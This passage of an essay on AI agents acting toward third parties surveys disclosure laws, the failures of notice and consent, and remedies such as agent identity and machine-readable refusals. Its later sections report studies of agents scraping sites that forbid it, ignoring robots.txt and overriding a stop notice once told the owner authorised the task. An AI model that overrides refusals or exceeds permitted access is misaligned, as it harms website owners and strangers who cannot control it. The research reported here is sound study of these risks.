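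Colorado's new law regulates decisions, and it covers conversations only if they affect one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that a business must give notice before automated technology "materially influences" an important decision about someone, in fields such as employment, lending and health care. If the decision goes against them, the business must send them an explanation within 30 days. They can then ask to see and correct the data it used and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a review by a human who can change the decision. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation.

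Arnold & Porter include residential real estate among seven covered fields, while Davis Wright Tremaine list only six and leave it out. Even if the law covers rentals, it excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a human to review. The summary that left out the son's school would therefore need no notice, though it may have affected the landlord's decision more than the drafted reply did. A separate law on chatbot safety and disclosure also takes effect in January, according to Ungovr's *Colorado*.

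### Phone calls

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, enforces one rule that requires permission. As the FCC (2024) explains, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 prohibits using an artificial or prerecorded voice to call a home line without the prior express consent of the person called, unless an exemption applies. A similar rule covers calls to mobile phones. In February 2024, the FCC ruled that voices generated by AI count as artificial. The caller is responsible for getting consent, and the person called can sue for $500 per call, or up to three times that if the violation was deliberate. But since a 2025 Supreme Court decision, trial courts no longer have to follow the FCC's reading of the Act.

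The consent can be minimal. The FCC has long treated giving someone your number as permission for ordinary calls from them. Ana probably gave her landlord her number in case a pipe burst, but he could argue that this also gave his agent permission to call her about the rent, which would surprise her.

Later in 2024, the FCC proposed rules that would have made such consent more specific. According to the Federal Register (2024), callers would have to disclose their use of AI-generated calls when asking for consent, and again on each such call. The proposal also aimed to protect people with disabilities who use AI to make phone calls. Comments closed in October 2024. Kelley Drye's *Look Who's Calling* reports that a year later the FCC's three commissioners unanimously approved proposals to drop or simplify several call rules, and asked whether to change the rules on withdrawing consent.

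### What each law would do for Ana

The table assumes that Ana lives wherever the law applies, and that her landlord is a small business that rents out flats regularly.

| Law | Mail filter | Drafting assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | No notice | No notice if he properly reviews the draft | Notice by the first message |
| California's bot law | No notice | No notice | Probably no notice, because he uses his own account and may not intend to mislead |
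| California's AB 1609 (expected from January 2027) | No notice | No notice | No notice, because his business is too small |
| Utah | No notice | No notice | Notice only if she clearly asks, and only if he counts as a supplier |
| Maine | No notice | No notice | Probably notice |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | No notice | Possibly, if the law covers rents and the draft influenced his refusal | Possibly, if the law covers rents |
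| Federal rules on calls | Not covered | Not covered | Email not covered; an AI voice call would need her prior consent |

None of these laws requires anyone to tell Ana about the mail filter, and hardly any require disclosure of the drafting assistant. Not telling her is roughly right when the landlord reads and adopts the draft, since the decision is his. It is harder to defend when he reads a summary instead of her letter, because she might have phoned him if she had known.

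### Private sellers and calls to shops

The American laws mostly protect consumers from businesses, so they do little when the agent's user is a private person. Suppose Ana buys the lamp from a man whose agent chats with her in his name. In the EU, the agent's provider would have to make it identify itself as an AI. In Utah, someone selling one old lamp is unlikely to count as a supplier, and even in Maine a court might decide that a single private sale isn't trade. California's bot law applies to "any person", and the lamp counts as goods, but the seller's ordinary account probably isn't a bot. These laws would have given little help to the buyer who drove across Toronto for a keyboard if he had lived in the United States.

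When a consumer uses an AI agent to call a shop, such as a dog groomer, the shop's receptionist is the one who needs protection. Utah's and Maine's laws protect only buyers. Colorado's law covers decisions about consumers, AB 1609 covers a business's own chatbots, and California's bot law covers only online communication. Google's pricing calls announce that they are automated, but none of these state laws requires them to.

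The federal call rules could cover some of these calls by accident. The consent rule for home lines doesn't protect a salon's landline, but the rule for mobiles applies even if the owner uses the phone for work. A plumber who answers his own mobile might have a claim that a receptionist at a large garage lacks. Google could reply that he consented by advertising his number to customers, and it isn't clear who would win. Both would be protected under the European guidelines, which cover people acting for a company.

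Messages that aren't selling anything also fall outside most of the American laws. If the agent that emailed Rob Pike to thank him had pretended to be a human admirer, California's law would not have applied, because the email wasn't meant to sell him anything or influence his vote. AB 410 would have covered it.

### Could Washington override the state laws?

The Trump administration wants fewer state AI laws. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order with instructions for several agencies. The order told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal standard for AI reporting and disclosure that would supersede conflicting state laws. It also told the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, to explain when federal law overrides state rules that require AI models to alter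 truthful output.

FedScoop reported that the FCC's chair, Brendan Carr, said the agency would begin a proceeding and was open-minded about the result. The FCC had already asked in September 2025 about overriding state AI laws. California's attorney general and 23 others objected (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025), and the privacy group EPIC (2026) argued that Congress had never given the agency the power to do so.

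The FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement in July and took comments until the end of the month. Arnold & Porter report that the FTC criticised even Colorado's new law in it. The FTC argued that fear of liability for discrimination might lead companies to distort what their models say. This is a weak argument against disclosure laws, because an agent that identifies itself as AI is telling the truth. A federal disclosure standard from the FCC would threaten those laws more directly, if the FCC has the authority to issue one.

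Congress could override the states more securely. A bipartisan House draft from June would block state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A law like Maine's might survive because it regulates businesses that use chatbots, not companies that develop models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft would also override state AI laws. Democrats won the midterm elections and will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the mixture of state laws to continue, though a federal standard is possible. For now, people who deal with agents in the United States depend on state law.

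### Should the duty be wider?

The best reason to extend the duty to disclose to every agent is that the existing limits don't match where the harm occurs. Ana is misled in the same way whether her landlord owns one flat or a thousand, and whether she is buying a lamp or selling one. A general duty would also be easier to understand than the present rules, under which a plumber's protection may depend on the type of phone he answers.

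Requiring every AI agent to identify itself would help honest users too. Godazgar and colleagues found that people offer worse terms to a negotiator labelled as AI, so a landlord who discloses his agent is at a disadvantage to those who hide theirs. The rule would also be easier to enforce than one for private drafts, because providers can build in the notice and regulators can test it by sending the agent a message.

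Opponents can point to the cost. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Colorado's governor complained of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed the original law. But that law also required risk policies and impact assessments, whereas adding a line at the top of an email costs very little. The Senate committee's worry about court costs in California is more relevant, since a penalty for each message could lead to many lawsuits over trivial omissions. Legislators could reduce that problem by leaving enforcement to public authorities, as they did in AB 1609.

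Wider disclosure duties could also harm people who depend on agents. If someone who can't speak uses an AI voice to ring a garage, the mechanic might hang up on hearing that the voice is AI. The FCC recognised this risk when it proposed protections for disabled callers. The risk supports an exception for people who use AI as their own voice. Many of them would be composing the words themselves, which makes the AI closer to a drafting assistant than an agent.

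Another objection is that people stop noticing warnings that appear everywhere. The European Commission accepts this and asks providers to keep notices proportionate. The objection is weaker for agents than for drafts, because Ana can act on a notice that an agent is writing. She can ask to speak to her landlord instead, or not mention the school.

Disclosure laws can't do much about fraudsters, who will ignore them, particularly if they build their own agents. But the laws can change what large providers build, and the incidents with Muse and Amazon's Buy for Me suggest that ordinary products cause enough trouble to make this worthwhile. The case for a general disclosure duty on agents seems convincing to me, but it doesn't extend to drafting assistants, where the human sender can answer for the message.

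### Telling and asking

Even the broadest version of these duties would leave the choice with whoever uses the AI. Under Article 50, the landlord's AI agent may disclose that it is an AI and keep negotiating even if Ana objects. All the disclosure laws described here require someone to tell her about the AI, but almost none requires anyone to ask for her consent.

The federal rule on artificial voices is the exception, because it requires the caller to get consent before calling. Two of the new state laws give people weaker control, since neither lets them refuse the AI before it is used. Customers of large California businesses will be able to ask for a human during the conversation, and people who are denied a job or a loan in Colorado will be able to request a human review afterwards.

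These rights exist mainly where a large organisation deals with many individuals and already has staff who could take over. Ana's landlord could take over from his agent more easily than any company, since he would only have to answer his own email, but no law in the table clearly requires him to do so if she asks.

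## Why does notice and consent break down here?

If a new law required the landlord to get Ana's permission before using AI on their correspondence, he would presumably copy websites and send her a short notice with an "I agree" button. Privacy scholars have long argued that such buttons achieve little even for people who chose the service. Ana is in a worse position because she didn't choose the service.

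### The case against the button

Solove (2013), in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, describes a system that gives people rights over their data and leaves them to weigh each use. Once they agree, the law allows almost anything. Solove thinks even a careful person would fail to judge these uses well, because too many organisations hold data about her and much of the harm comes from combining pieces that different organisations collected over years. Each piece may have seemed harmless when she gave it away.

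Reading privacy policies also takes too long. In 2008 Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor calculated that a typical policy on a popular website had about 2,500 words and took ten minutes to read. An American visited roughly 1,460 different sites a year, so reading each site's policy once would have taken 244 hours, or 40 minutes a day. Policies have grown since. Solove notes in *Murky Consent* (2024) that Google's took two minutes to read in 1999 and thirty in 2018. He also cites a study of software licences in which making people click "I agree" beside the terms raised readership by only 1 percent.

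Shorter notices don't solve the problem. *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (Barocas and Nissenbaum, 2014) argues that a notice can't be both simple and accurate, because the details that matter would confuse even experienced users.

Their more original point is that a few people's consent can expose everyone else, which they call the "tyranny of the minority". Analysts at the American retailer Target studied what customers on its baby registry bought, then looked for the same pattern in other customers' purchases to work out who was probably pregnant. Not telling Target about a pregnancy therefore did little to keep it private.

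The same could happen to tenants. A property company might have a thousand flats, with two hundred tenants who let AI analyse their letters. The software finds that tenants who have stayed more than five years and always pay on the first of the month nearly always accept a rent increase in the end. The company already knows that Ana fits this description, so it can predict that she will give in, even if she refuses to let AI analyse her letter and it never does.

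### There is no moment to ask

A website can wait for a visitor's consent before it shows a page. But when Ana emails her landlord, his mail software processes her message before he knows she has written. An automatic reply asking for her permission would come too late, and if she wrote back to object, the same software would process her objection. He could put a notice in the lease, but a plumber or a stranger asking about an empty flat wouldn't see it. An agent that writes first has a similar problem, because it has to send a message to ask for permission.

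Some of the people affected write nothing themselves, so even a law that required every sender's consent would not cover them. *An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025), a commentary on the EU's abandoned draft regulation, gives the example of Alice and Bob, who both let their email provider analyse their messages. When Alice writes to Bob about Carol, the provider learns a great deal about Carol, who has not consented. Ana's letter exposes her son and her employer in the same way.

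Consent is even harder to get when a system uses old messages. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a program that imitates a person in chat. To build it, the lead author went through a personal archive that included exchanges with former partners and confidences from close friends, some of whom had since died. The researchers removed other people's names, which they say can limit what such a system recalls. The dead cannot give permission, and a former partner might not welcome a request to use intimate messages in a chatbot.

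### The provider doesn't know her

*Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) explains what privacy researchers call *interdependent privacy*, where one person's choices expose others, including people who don't use the service. Providers organise consent around accounts, so Google can show the landlord a settings page but can't show one to Ana if she uses another email service.

A provider could keep a register of people who object. To apply it, the provider would have to recognise those people in every customer's mailbox, whichever address they wrote from. This would require keeping a lasting record of them, even though they didn't want the provider to keep one.

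In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) see the same difficulty with assistants that keep track of whose information is whose. They reviewed 58 studies of assistants that were built for one user but ended up involving other people. The studies described 118 risks. Researchers had built or tested a response to 32 of them and only proposed one for another 70, which left 16 with no response. These counts reflect what researchers have worked on and don't measure how often people are harmed.

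For bystanders, the working tools mostly limit what a device captures, for example by filtering out voices other than the owner's. One system for shared virtual reality crops camera images and uploads them only after the user, rather than the bystander, confirms. Ways for bystanders to consent on the spot or opt out were still proposals.

### Saying no has a price

Someone who rejects cookies can usually still read the page. European regulators presume that consent isn't freely given if a company makes its service conditional on data it doesn't need. But Ana is dealing with her landlord rather than choosing whether to use a service. She needs him to read her letter and, ideally, to feel kindly towards her, so refusing consent seems risky.

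With shops, it depends on the alternatives. A customer who dislikes one shop's agent can try another, unless the other shops use agents too.

Consent is harder to get from a friend. Suppose Ana's oldest friend gets migraines from screens, so she has an AI summarise her email and asks whether Ana minds. Ana minds a little, because she writes long letters and likes to think of her friend reading them. But if she says so, her friend will either put up with the pain or read fewer letters, so Ana says it's fine. The friend did nothing wrong by asking, but she still doesn't know what Ana thinks.

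### How far one yes travels

Jenkins and colleagues give the example of an agent booking a table. It gives the user's address to one restaurant, the booking fails, and it moves on to another. The first restaurant still has the address, though the user got nothing in return and might have preferred to deal only with the second.

Someone who agrees to deal with another party's AI agent can also have their information shared with agents they didn't agree to. Suppose Ana agrees to negotiate with a landlord's agent. To decide how much she can afford, the agent consults a tenant-screening agent, which consults another that estimates incomes. Three companies now have information about her wages, although she agreed to deal with only one agent.

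Permissions can also combine into something nobody approved. ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* describes an agent that a company has authorised to read its customer records and to write to its marketing system. When the agent moves a customer's details from one to the other, it puts them to a new use that the customer never agreed to.

Withdrawing consent is even harder than giving it. Jenkins and colleagues warn that if someone changes their mind halfway through a task, another agent may continue as if they still consented. ITPro reports that an agent's login credentials can keep working for hours after someone has revoked its access. If a withdrawal has to pass through five agents, and each has a 90 percent chance of obeying it and passing it on, the chance that all five do so is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent.

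Experience with the web suggests that 90 percent is generous. According to *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), advertising systems often send a visitor's data with a note that the visitor has opted out, and rely on the recipients to delete it. ITPro reports that 81 percent of large American sites already ignored visitors' opt-out signals before Google removed a privacy control from its Analytics service in June 2026, and 87 percent did afterward.

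An agent could ask for consent again at each step, but Jenkins and colleagues expect people to start approving requests out of habit, as they do with cookie banners. Maurice Sikkink, chief technology officer of the software company Stormly, told ITPro that a consent pop-up at every step would make agents "almost pointless".

### The arithmetic of a group thread

The lift in Ana's building has broken down, and the tenants are discussing it in an email thread. Suppose each of them uses an AI assistant with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that one tenant doesn't use an assistant is 1 − *p*, so the chance that none of *n* tenants does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one does is

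1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 0.3, this comes to 83 percent for five people and 97 percent for ten. The 0.3 is only illustrative, but the result doesn't depend much on the exact number. Even at 0.1, a thread of ten has a 65 percent chance of including at least one assistant.

If the law required unanimous consent, each tenant with an assistant would need permission from everyone else in the thread. A thread of ten about a broken lift would have three such tenants on average, each asking nine people, for a total of 27 requests. If each person agrees nine times out of ten, a tenant's chance of getting all nine permissions is 0.9⁹, or 39 percent. A small minority of objectors could therefore stop most tenants with assistants from using them.

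Use probably isn't independent, though. Employers switch assistants on for all their staff, and default settings differ between countries. To see the effect, suppose *p* is 0.55 in half of all threads and 0.05 in the other half, which keeps the average at 0.3.

| People in the thread | At least one uses AI, if use is independent | At least one uses AI, if use is clustered | Average number of requests | Chance that one user gets everyone's permission |
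|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 45% | 0.6 | 90% |
| 5 | 83% | 60% | 6 | 66% |
| 10 | 97% | 70% | 27 | 39% |

Clustering makes more threads free of AI. In the extreme case, where either everyone in a thread uses an assistant or nobody does, the chance that a thread is free of AI is 30 percent whatever its size. But clustering only concentrates requests in the threads where many people use assistants, without reducing the average number. A thread that connects people from several unrelated workplaces will be closer to the independent case.

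The table leaves out some practical problems with asking for consent. On Thursday somebody copies in the lift company, and everyone with an assistant has to ask for consent again, although the earlier messages are already quoted underneath. Then Marek, who wants nothing to do with AI, refuses. A neighbour with poor eyesight, whose assistant condenses long threads for her, must now stop using it unless the others start a new thread without Marek. All-party consent laws also give each person a veto, but that veto applies to a recording, which someone can switch off.

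### Tired of being asked

People who use agents already complain of too many questions. Ashley Zlatinov, who works on product policy at Anthropic, described agents that ask for approval "every 15 or 20 seconds" and warned of *consent fatigue*, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Zlatinov suggested always asking about high-risk actions and letting users adjust the rest. Counterparties have no such settings. They would get separate questions from each correspondent's product, and perhaps new ones whenever a correspondent changed products. According to one study that Chen and colleagues reviewed, agents' requests for information can already burden the user's colleagues. Requests for consent would add to that burden.

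Cookie banners are the largest trial of mass consent so far. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of about 1,000 internet users by the German research group Bitkom, in which 76 percent said the banners annoyed them. *Nobody should control the end user* (2025) summarises earlier research in which tired users stopped paying attention and accepted cookies automatically. The EU's data protection authorities have acknowledged this "click fatigue", but Solove points out that their guidance leaves companies to solve it.

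A notice that requires no response is less tiresome, but people still have to see it. Tech Policy Press' *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise* criticises online platforms for putting AI labels where few people will look. People seem to have less trouble understanding the words. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on images, cites research in which most people correctly understood "AI-generated". But Ana wouldn't learn from that term who keeps her letter or whether the landlord has read it.

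People may also believe a label without acting on it. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that an AI model had written it, some that a human expert had, and others saw no label. Of those who saw a label, 92 percent believed it. The messages shifted opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change that shift, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they would share it. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two large experiments with a similar result: labels describing how an image was made tended to explain its origin without changing whether people engaged with it.

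AI labels can mislead people. ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* describes an experiment with 433 people, published in 2026, in which AI labels made true posts seem less credible and false posts more credible. The absence of a label also affects people's judgment. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work in which people often treated content without a warning as though someone had checked it. If only some assistants labeled their emails, Ana might assume that every unlabeled one was a person's own work.

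The label experiments tested public posts, policy arguments and pictures of faces, where the reader had little to decide. The loan customers bought far less when told at the start of a sales call that a chatbot was speaking, so people do respond to a notice when it bears on a choice they are about to make. The label experiments are better evidence against treating silence after a notice as agreement, since someone can read the notice, believe it and carry on as before.

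### Where asking still works

Solove doesn't want to abolish consent, because the government would then decide what people may share and could easily become too controlling. People also want different things. In the Bitkom survey, 24 percent said they accepted all cookies, 21 percent rejected them all and 33 percent chose individually. No single rule would suit all three groups. Tenants probably vary as much. Marek would refuse every agent, while a nurse on night shifts might prefer one to a landlord who answers only at noon.

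Some of the failures also come from bad design. *Senseful Consense* cites an analysis of the 500 most popular German websites, which found that 86 percent of those with a "reject" option used visual tricks to steer people towards accepting. *Nobody should control the end user* mentions evidence that people think harder when a choice is meaningful. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* argues that people who say they value privacy but give it away are choosing consistently but with incomplete information, which is a reason to inform them better.

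This is a good defence against the complaint that nobody cares what they click. Better design could make requests clearer and rarer, but it can't create a chance to ask for consent before the first email arrives, or stop Marek from vetoing AI involvement in the tenants' thread.

Notice and consent works much better for a phone call between two people. Both are on the line, asking for consent takes one sentence, and a refusal doesn't have to end the call. Google's 2018 trial of Duplex allowed for refusals by having a human operator ready to take over.

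Asking for consent is also practical in a recorded meeting, even with ten people in the room. One AI note-taker serves everybody, so the host can ask once and get nine answers within a minute. Someone may well say no, in which case a person takes notes by hand. This works less well when people join after the host has asked, or when the host is also their boss, which can make it harder to refuse. Chen and colleagues note that meeting platforms differ in how they notify people and ask for consent, so much depends on which one the host uses.

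The agent's bargaining with Ana was more like a phone call than a mail filter, because only two sides were involved, they exchanged messages all evening, and the landlord could have taken over. The agent could have asked her, "I'm an AI assistant handling this for him. Would you rather wait until he can answer himself?" She could have understood and answered that question. Her dependence on the landlord would make her agreement to deal with the AI less reliable, but she would at least have a way to refuse. For the offer to be real, the landlord would have to be prepared to write back.

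For the mail filter, notice may be the only option. Susser argues in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent* that notices are worth keeping even where consent has failed, because they still give people some control. If Ana knew that her landlord read only summaries, she could mention the school in the first line.

Barocas and Nissenbaum point out that consent works better in medicine, where less depends on it. Before a patient sees the consent form for a risky or unusual treatment, other experts have already judged whether anyone should offer it. In data privacy, the only check has usually been the decision of the person clicking "I agree."

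## What could protect people who were never asked?

Rules could protect Ana whether or not anyone asks for her agreement, much as the experts who vet treatments protect patients. They might require her landlord's agent to identify itself, require his software to respect a refusal, or prohibit some uses of her letter. Each of these rules would have a downside for someone.

### Proving who sent the agent

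The agent that bargained with Ana wrote from her landlord's account, so she could not tell the agent from the landlord. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes three tools that could help. *Identity binding* links an agent to a legal person, as a number plate links a car to its owner. A *certificate* gives assurance about an agent, such as that it deletes sensitive information after use. An *agent ID* identifies one copy of an agent working for one user, and can include the identity binding and certificates.

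With these tools, the landlord would sign a digital statement that his agent may negotiate Ana's rent until the end of December. He would sign with a secret key, and anyone could check the signature with the matching public key. The agent would attach the statement to its first message. Ana's email program would check the signature and display a notice that an AI agent is writing on the landlord's behalf. If the agent later agreed to 4 percent, the statement would also help Ana argue that the agent had appeared to have his authority.

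In Europe, the signatures could come from digital identity wallets, which are apps that let people prove facts about themselves. EU countries are due to offer them by the end of 2026. WE BUILD's *Trusted Identities for AI Agents* (2026), a position paper with signatories from Google, Visa Europe and Bosch, proposes using the wallets to confirm the link between a person and their agent. It calls for an EU strategy, technical standards and trials, so this is still mostly a plan. GLEIF (2026), the foundation that oversees a global system of company identification codes, has proposed a similar credential for agents that make payments.

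Card networks are further along, and Mastercard allows only registered agents to pay. But Birch (2026) points out in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* that registration doesn't prove whom an agent works for or what that person authorised.

Such proof can also reveal too much. WE BUILD describes an agent told to buy a pair of shoes for up to €100. A shop that could read the whole instruction would know it could charge €100, just as the lamp seller's agent charged Ana $18 once it had worked out her limit. So the agent needs to prove that it may pay the agreed price without revealing its limit. The wallets already provide part of what is needed, because they let people prove one fact while withholding others.

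Shops would benefit first, because they can turn away agents without identification. Ana would benefit only if her email program checked for it. Even then, a message without identification could come from either the landlord or an agent using the landlord's account.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 leading AI agents and found that few could be reliably identified. For 21, it found no stated practice of disclosing by default that the agent was AI. Seven published stable technical details that a website could use to recognise them, while six imitated an ordinary Chrome browser. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. The index predates Muse and Dots, and it relied on what companies had published rather than on tests of the agents.

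Certificates can even mislead. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites, often without checking their policies. One study found that sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than those without it, perhaps because the worst sites had the most to gain from looking respectable.

### Refusals that software can read

Since the 1990s, website owners have been able to use a file called robots.txt to list the pages that automated visitors should leave alone. Compliance is voluntary, and AI companies disagree about whether the file applies to agents. PPC Land reports that in December 2025 OpenAI removed its commitment to obey the file from its description of ChatGPT-User, the program that opens pages for ChatGPT's users. Google says that such programs generally ignore the file because a person asked for the page. Anthropic says that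 all its bots respect it.

Perplexity, whose browser agent is in Staufer and colleagues' index, argues that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" and should therefore be allowed to open pages that are closed to crawlers. The comparison is reasonable when a user wants to read a single page, but weaker when the software opens far more pages than a person would.

The companies' practice largely matches what they say. For *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) logged the requests that AI services made to websites the researchers controlled between September and November 2026. Anthropic's program had read robots.txt within the previous hour for 99.9 percent of its page requests. OpenAI's never requested the file, and the researchers could trace no such request to xAI, which makes the Grok models. xAI's requests looked like those of an ordinary browser. Because the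 test sites let everyone in, the experiment did not test whether the services obey a refusal.

In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) told six AI agents to scrape, or automatically copy, the home pages of 1,626 popular websites that prohibit scraping. Five of the agents almost always did so, and the sixth, running on Grok, declined 11 percent of the time. When the prompt told the agents to comply with each site's rules, Claude Opus 4.6 declined on 40 percent of the sites. Compliance rose above 70 percent for Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only when the prompt included the rules themselves.

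The test was strict, since opening one page counted as a violation, and newer models may do better. The 180 people tested for comparison complied about as rarely as the agents. Still, the results suggest that a refusal works much better in the text an agent is already processing than on a page it has to look up.

In another experiment that supports this, Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, had a server show a short notice at login asking AI agents to leave. The four models that reliably received it obeyed between 55 and 100 percent of the time. In a smaller trial, one of them, GPT-4o, always left when it saw only the notice, but stayed in four out of five trials when the researcher told it that the owner had authorised the task. These models are also old, but the conflict between a stranger's refusal and a user's instruction remains.

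Ana could write "Please answer me yourself, not through an AI" at the top of her email. The agent would process that sentence along with the rest and might well comply. But the landlord has told it to settle the rent, and it might give his instruction priority. Providers would have to decide in advance that such a refusal overrides the user's instruction.

A business could set more detailed terms. Kadaboina proposes that the party an agent contacts publish its rules as separate, machine-readable clauses. A shop, for example, could accept orders from agents but forbid them to store its prices. The agent would have to record whether it understands and accepts each clause, and cite the relevant one before every action. Kadaboina designed the system for dealings between two programs, and it relies on the agent to keep an honest record of its own reasoning.

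Email senders could refuse AI summaries with a label like "Personal" on an envelope. Ana would tick a box when sending her email, and the landlord's software would still check it for spam but show him the full text without a summary. Reading it would take him a minute. Advertisers would soon tick the box too, so the software might have to honour it only for people the user already corresponds with. That would help Ana but not a stranger with something important to say.

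### Approvals, limits and local processing

Providers already make agents stop for approval before some actions, but mainly those that could hurt the user. Staufer and colleagues found that browser agents asked only before risky steps such as logging in or paying. To protect the man who drove to Robb's building, the agent should have asked Robb before sharing an address, accepting a price, arranging a meeting or claiming that Robb was at home. One approval covering both the sale and the pickup would have taken Robb a few seconds.

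With an approval step, the buyer might have had to wait until Robb looked at his phone, but that is better than a wasted drive. Approval is limited because the user who gives it has his own interests in mind. Ana's landlord would happily approve a lease at 6 percent, so an approval step protects her from an agent's mistakes but not from terms her landlord wants.

Limits on unsolicited contact would protect people's time. American law lets businesses send marketing emails to strangers until the recipients opt out, whereas EU law generally requires individuals' consent first. Neither rule was designed for other unsolicited messages from AI agents, such as thank-you letters. A provider could cap how many new people an agent may contact, but even a low cap could allow a large number of messages in total. If each of Muse's roughly 2.5 million daily users had an agent that wrote to two strangers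 a day, strangers would receive about 5 million messages daily.

Limiting calls to each recipient would do more to protect them. Google could call a dog groomer once a day and give the answer to every customer who asked for a price. The groomer would get fewer calls, but some customers would get an outdated quote. Chen and colleagues found the same problem with AI services that store and reuse web pages. The services' answers could reflect an old version of a page for half an hour to more than a day.

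Anyone who receives a message from an AI agent should be able to find the person behind it. Kgomo suggests that an agent say whose authority it is using, what that authority permits and how to reach someone who can stop it. This would help a recipient who gets a second email after refusing the first.

Processing messages on the user's device would keep Ana's letter from the provider, but it wouldn't prevent mistakes, as Apple's false summaries showed. The landlord might need a newer phone and get worse summaries from a smaller model. An agent that negotiates all evening usually needs a larger model in a data centre, so Ana has to trust the provider's promise to delete her words.

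### What companies ask of their models

Anthropic publishes a constitution describing how Claude should behave. Under it, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation without representing their interests, and should not deceive third parties on a user's behalf. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, is mainly about whose instructions a model should follow. It protects outsiders mostly through limits on harm and on disclosing private information. Models are also expected to keep the side effects of a task under control.

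Google and Meta make their clearest commitments about specific products. Google promises that its automated calls will identify themselves, which directly protects the person who answers. Muse's requests for permission go to the user, so if a request is unclear, as Robb says it was, the buyer has no protection of his own.

Anthropic's standard fits Ana's case best. An agent following it could press her for 6 percent but couldn't invent a rival tenant, and it probably couldn't pose as the landlord. But a company's rules for its model give Ana no claim against anyone. She doesn't know which model is writing to her, and the company can change its rules.

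Anthropic also forbids Claude from denying that it is an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Like Utah's law, this does nothing for people who never think to ask. Even if one person in ten became suspicious while talking to an agent, and half of those asked, the rule would help only one in twenty.

Asking is also awkward. If Ana wrote "Are you a robot?" and her landlord was writing the replies himself, she might offend him, and she needs his goodwill. By the time the quick replies made her wonder, she would already have mentioned her son's school. The EU duty to disclose at the start avoids both problems.

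### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, *contextual integrity*, doesn't depend on consent. Under this theory, sharing information is appropriate if it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. Guo and colleagues list five features that define those norms: the type of information, the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient and the *transmission principle*, which is the condition on which the information is shared. For example, a doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's illness in confidence, but telling the patient's employer changes the recipient and usually breaks the norm.

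When the landlord's mail filter summarises Ana's email, most of these features stay the same. The landlord is still the recipient and still uses what she wrote to decide on her request. If the provider only processes the text for him and then deletes it, little has changed. If the provider trains a model on the text, it becomes a recipient with its own purpose. The training therefore violates contextual integrity, regardless of what Ana agreed to. The same standard protects her son, though he wrote nothing and nobody could have got his consent.

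The agent is harder to judge, because a landlord bargaining in person could also have used what Ana wrote about the school, and the norm is unclear even without AI. Nissenbaum treats a break with established norms as a warning, then asks whether the new practice serves the purposes of the setting. People who disagree about what landlords owe their tenants will disagree about whether it does, so somebody, probably a regulator, would have to decide.

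In Guo and colleagues' experiment, where participants tolerated fewer identifying details from AI agents, each message came in nine versions, ranging from vague and anonymous to detailed and fully identifying. When the message was about somebody else, recipients were more willing to accept detailed versions that didn't identify the person if an AI agent shared them. This result was exploratory and came from scenarios that already broke privacy norms, but it suggests that an agent might do better to leave out names than to leave out everything.

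### Loyalty, liability and a human to talk to

Some privacy scholars want companies to owe people duties that can't be waived by clicking "agree". In *Murky Consent*, Solove proposes duties to be loyal, to avoid unreasonable risks and to avoid thwarting people's reasonable expectations. The Data Care Act, a bill that US senators first introduced in 2018, would require online services to show care and loyalty towards their "end users". The bill would protect the landlord, who uses the service, but not Ana.

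Extending loyalty to Ana would create a conflict, because an agent can't seek the highest rent for the landlord and the lowest for her. Lawyers have a narrower duty that fits better. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer dealing with someone who has no lawyer mustn't pretend to be neutral. If the lawyer should realise that the person misunderstands the lawyer's role, the lawyer must make a reasonable effort to correct them. An agent with a similar duty would have to tell Ana that it wasn't her landlord. The landlord could no longer benefit from her mistake, but the agent could still bargain hard.

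A duty protects people only if someone is liable when an agent breaks it. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) cite a Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. But they warn that technical systems can show that someone authorised an agent without showing who is legally responsible for it, especially when several companies' agents work together.

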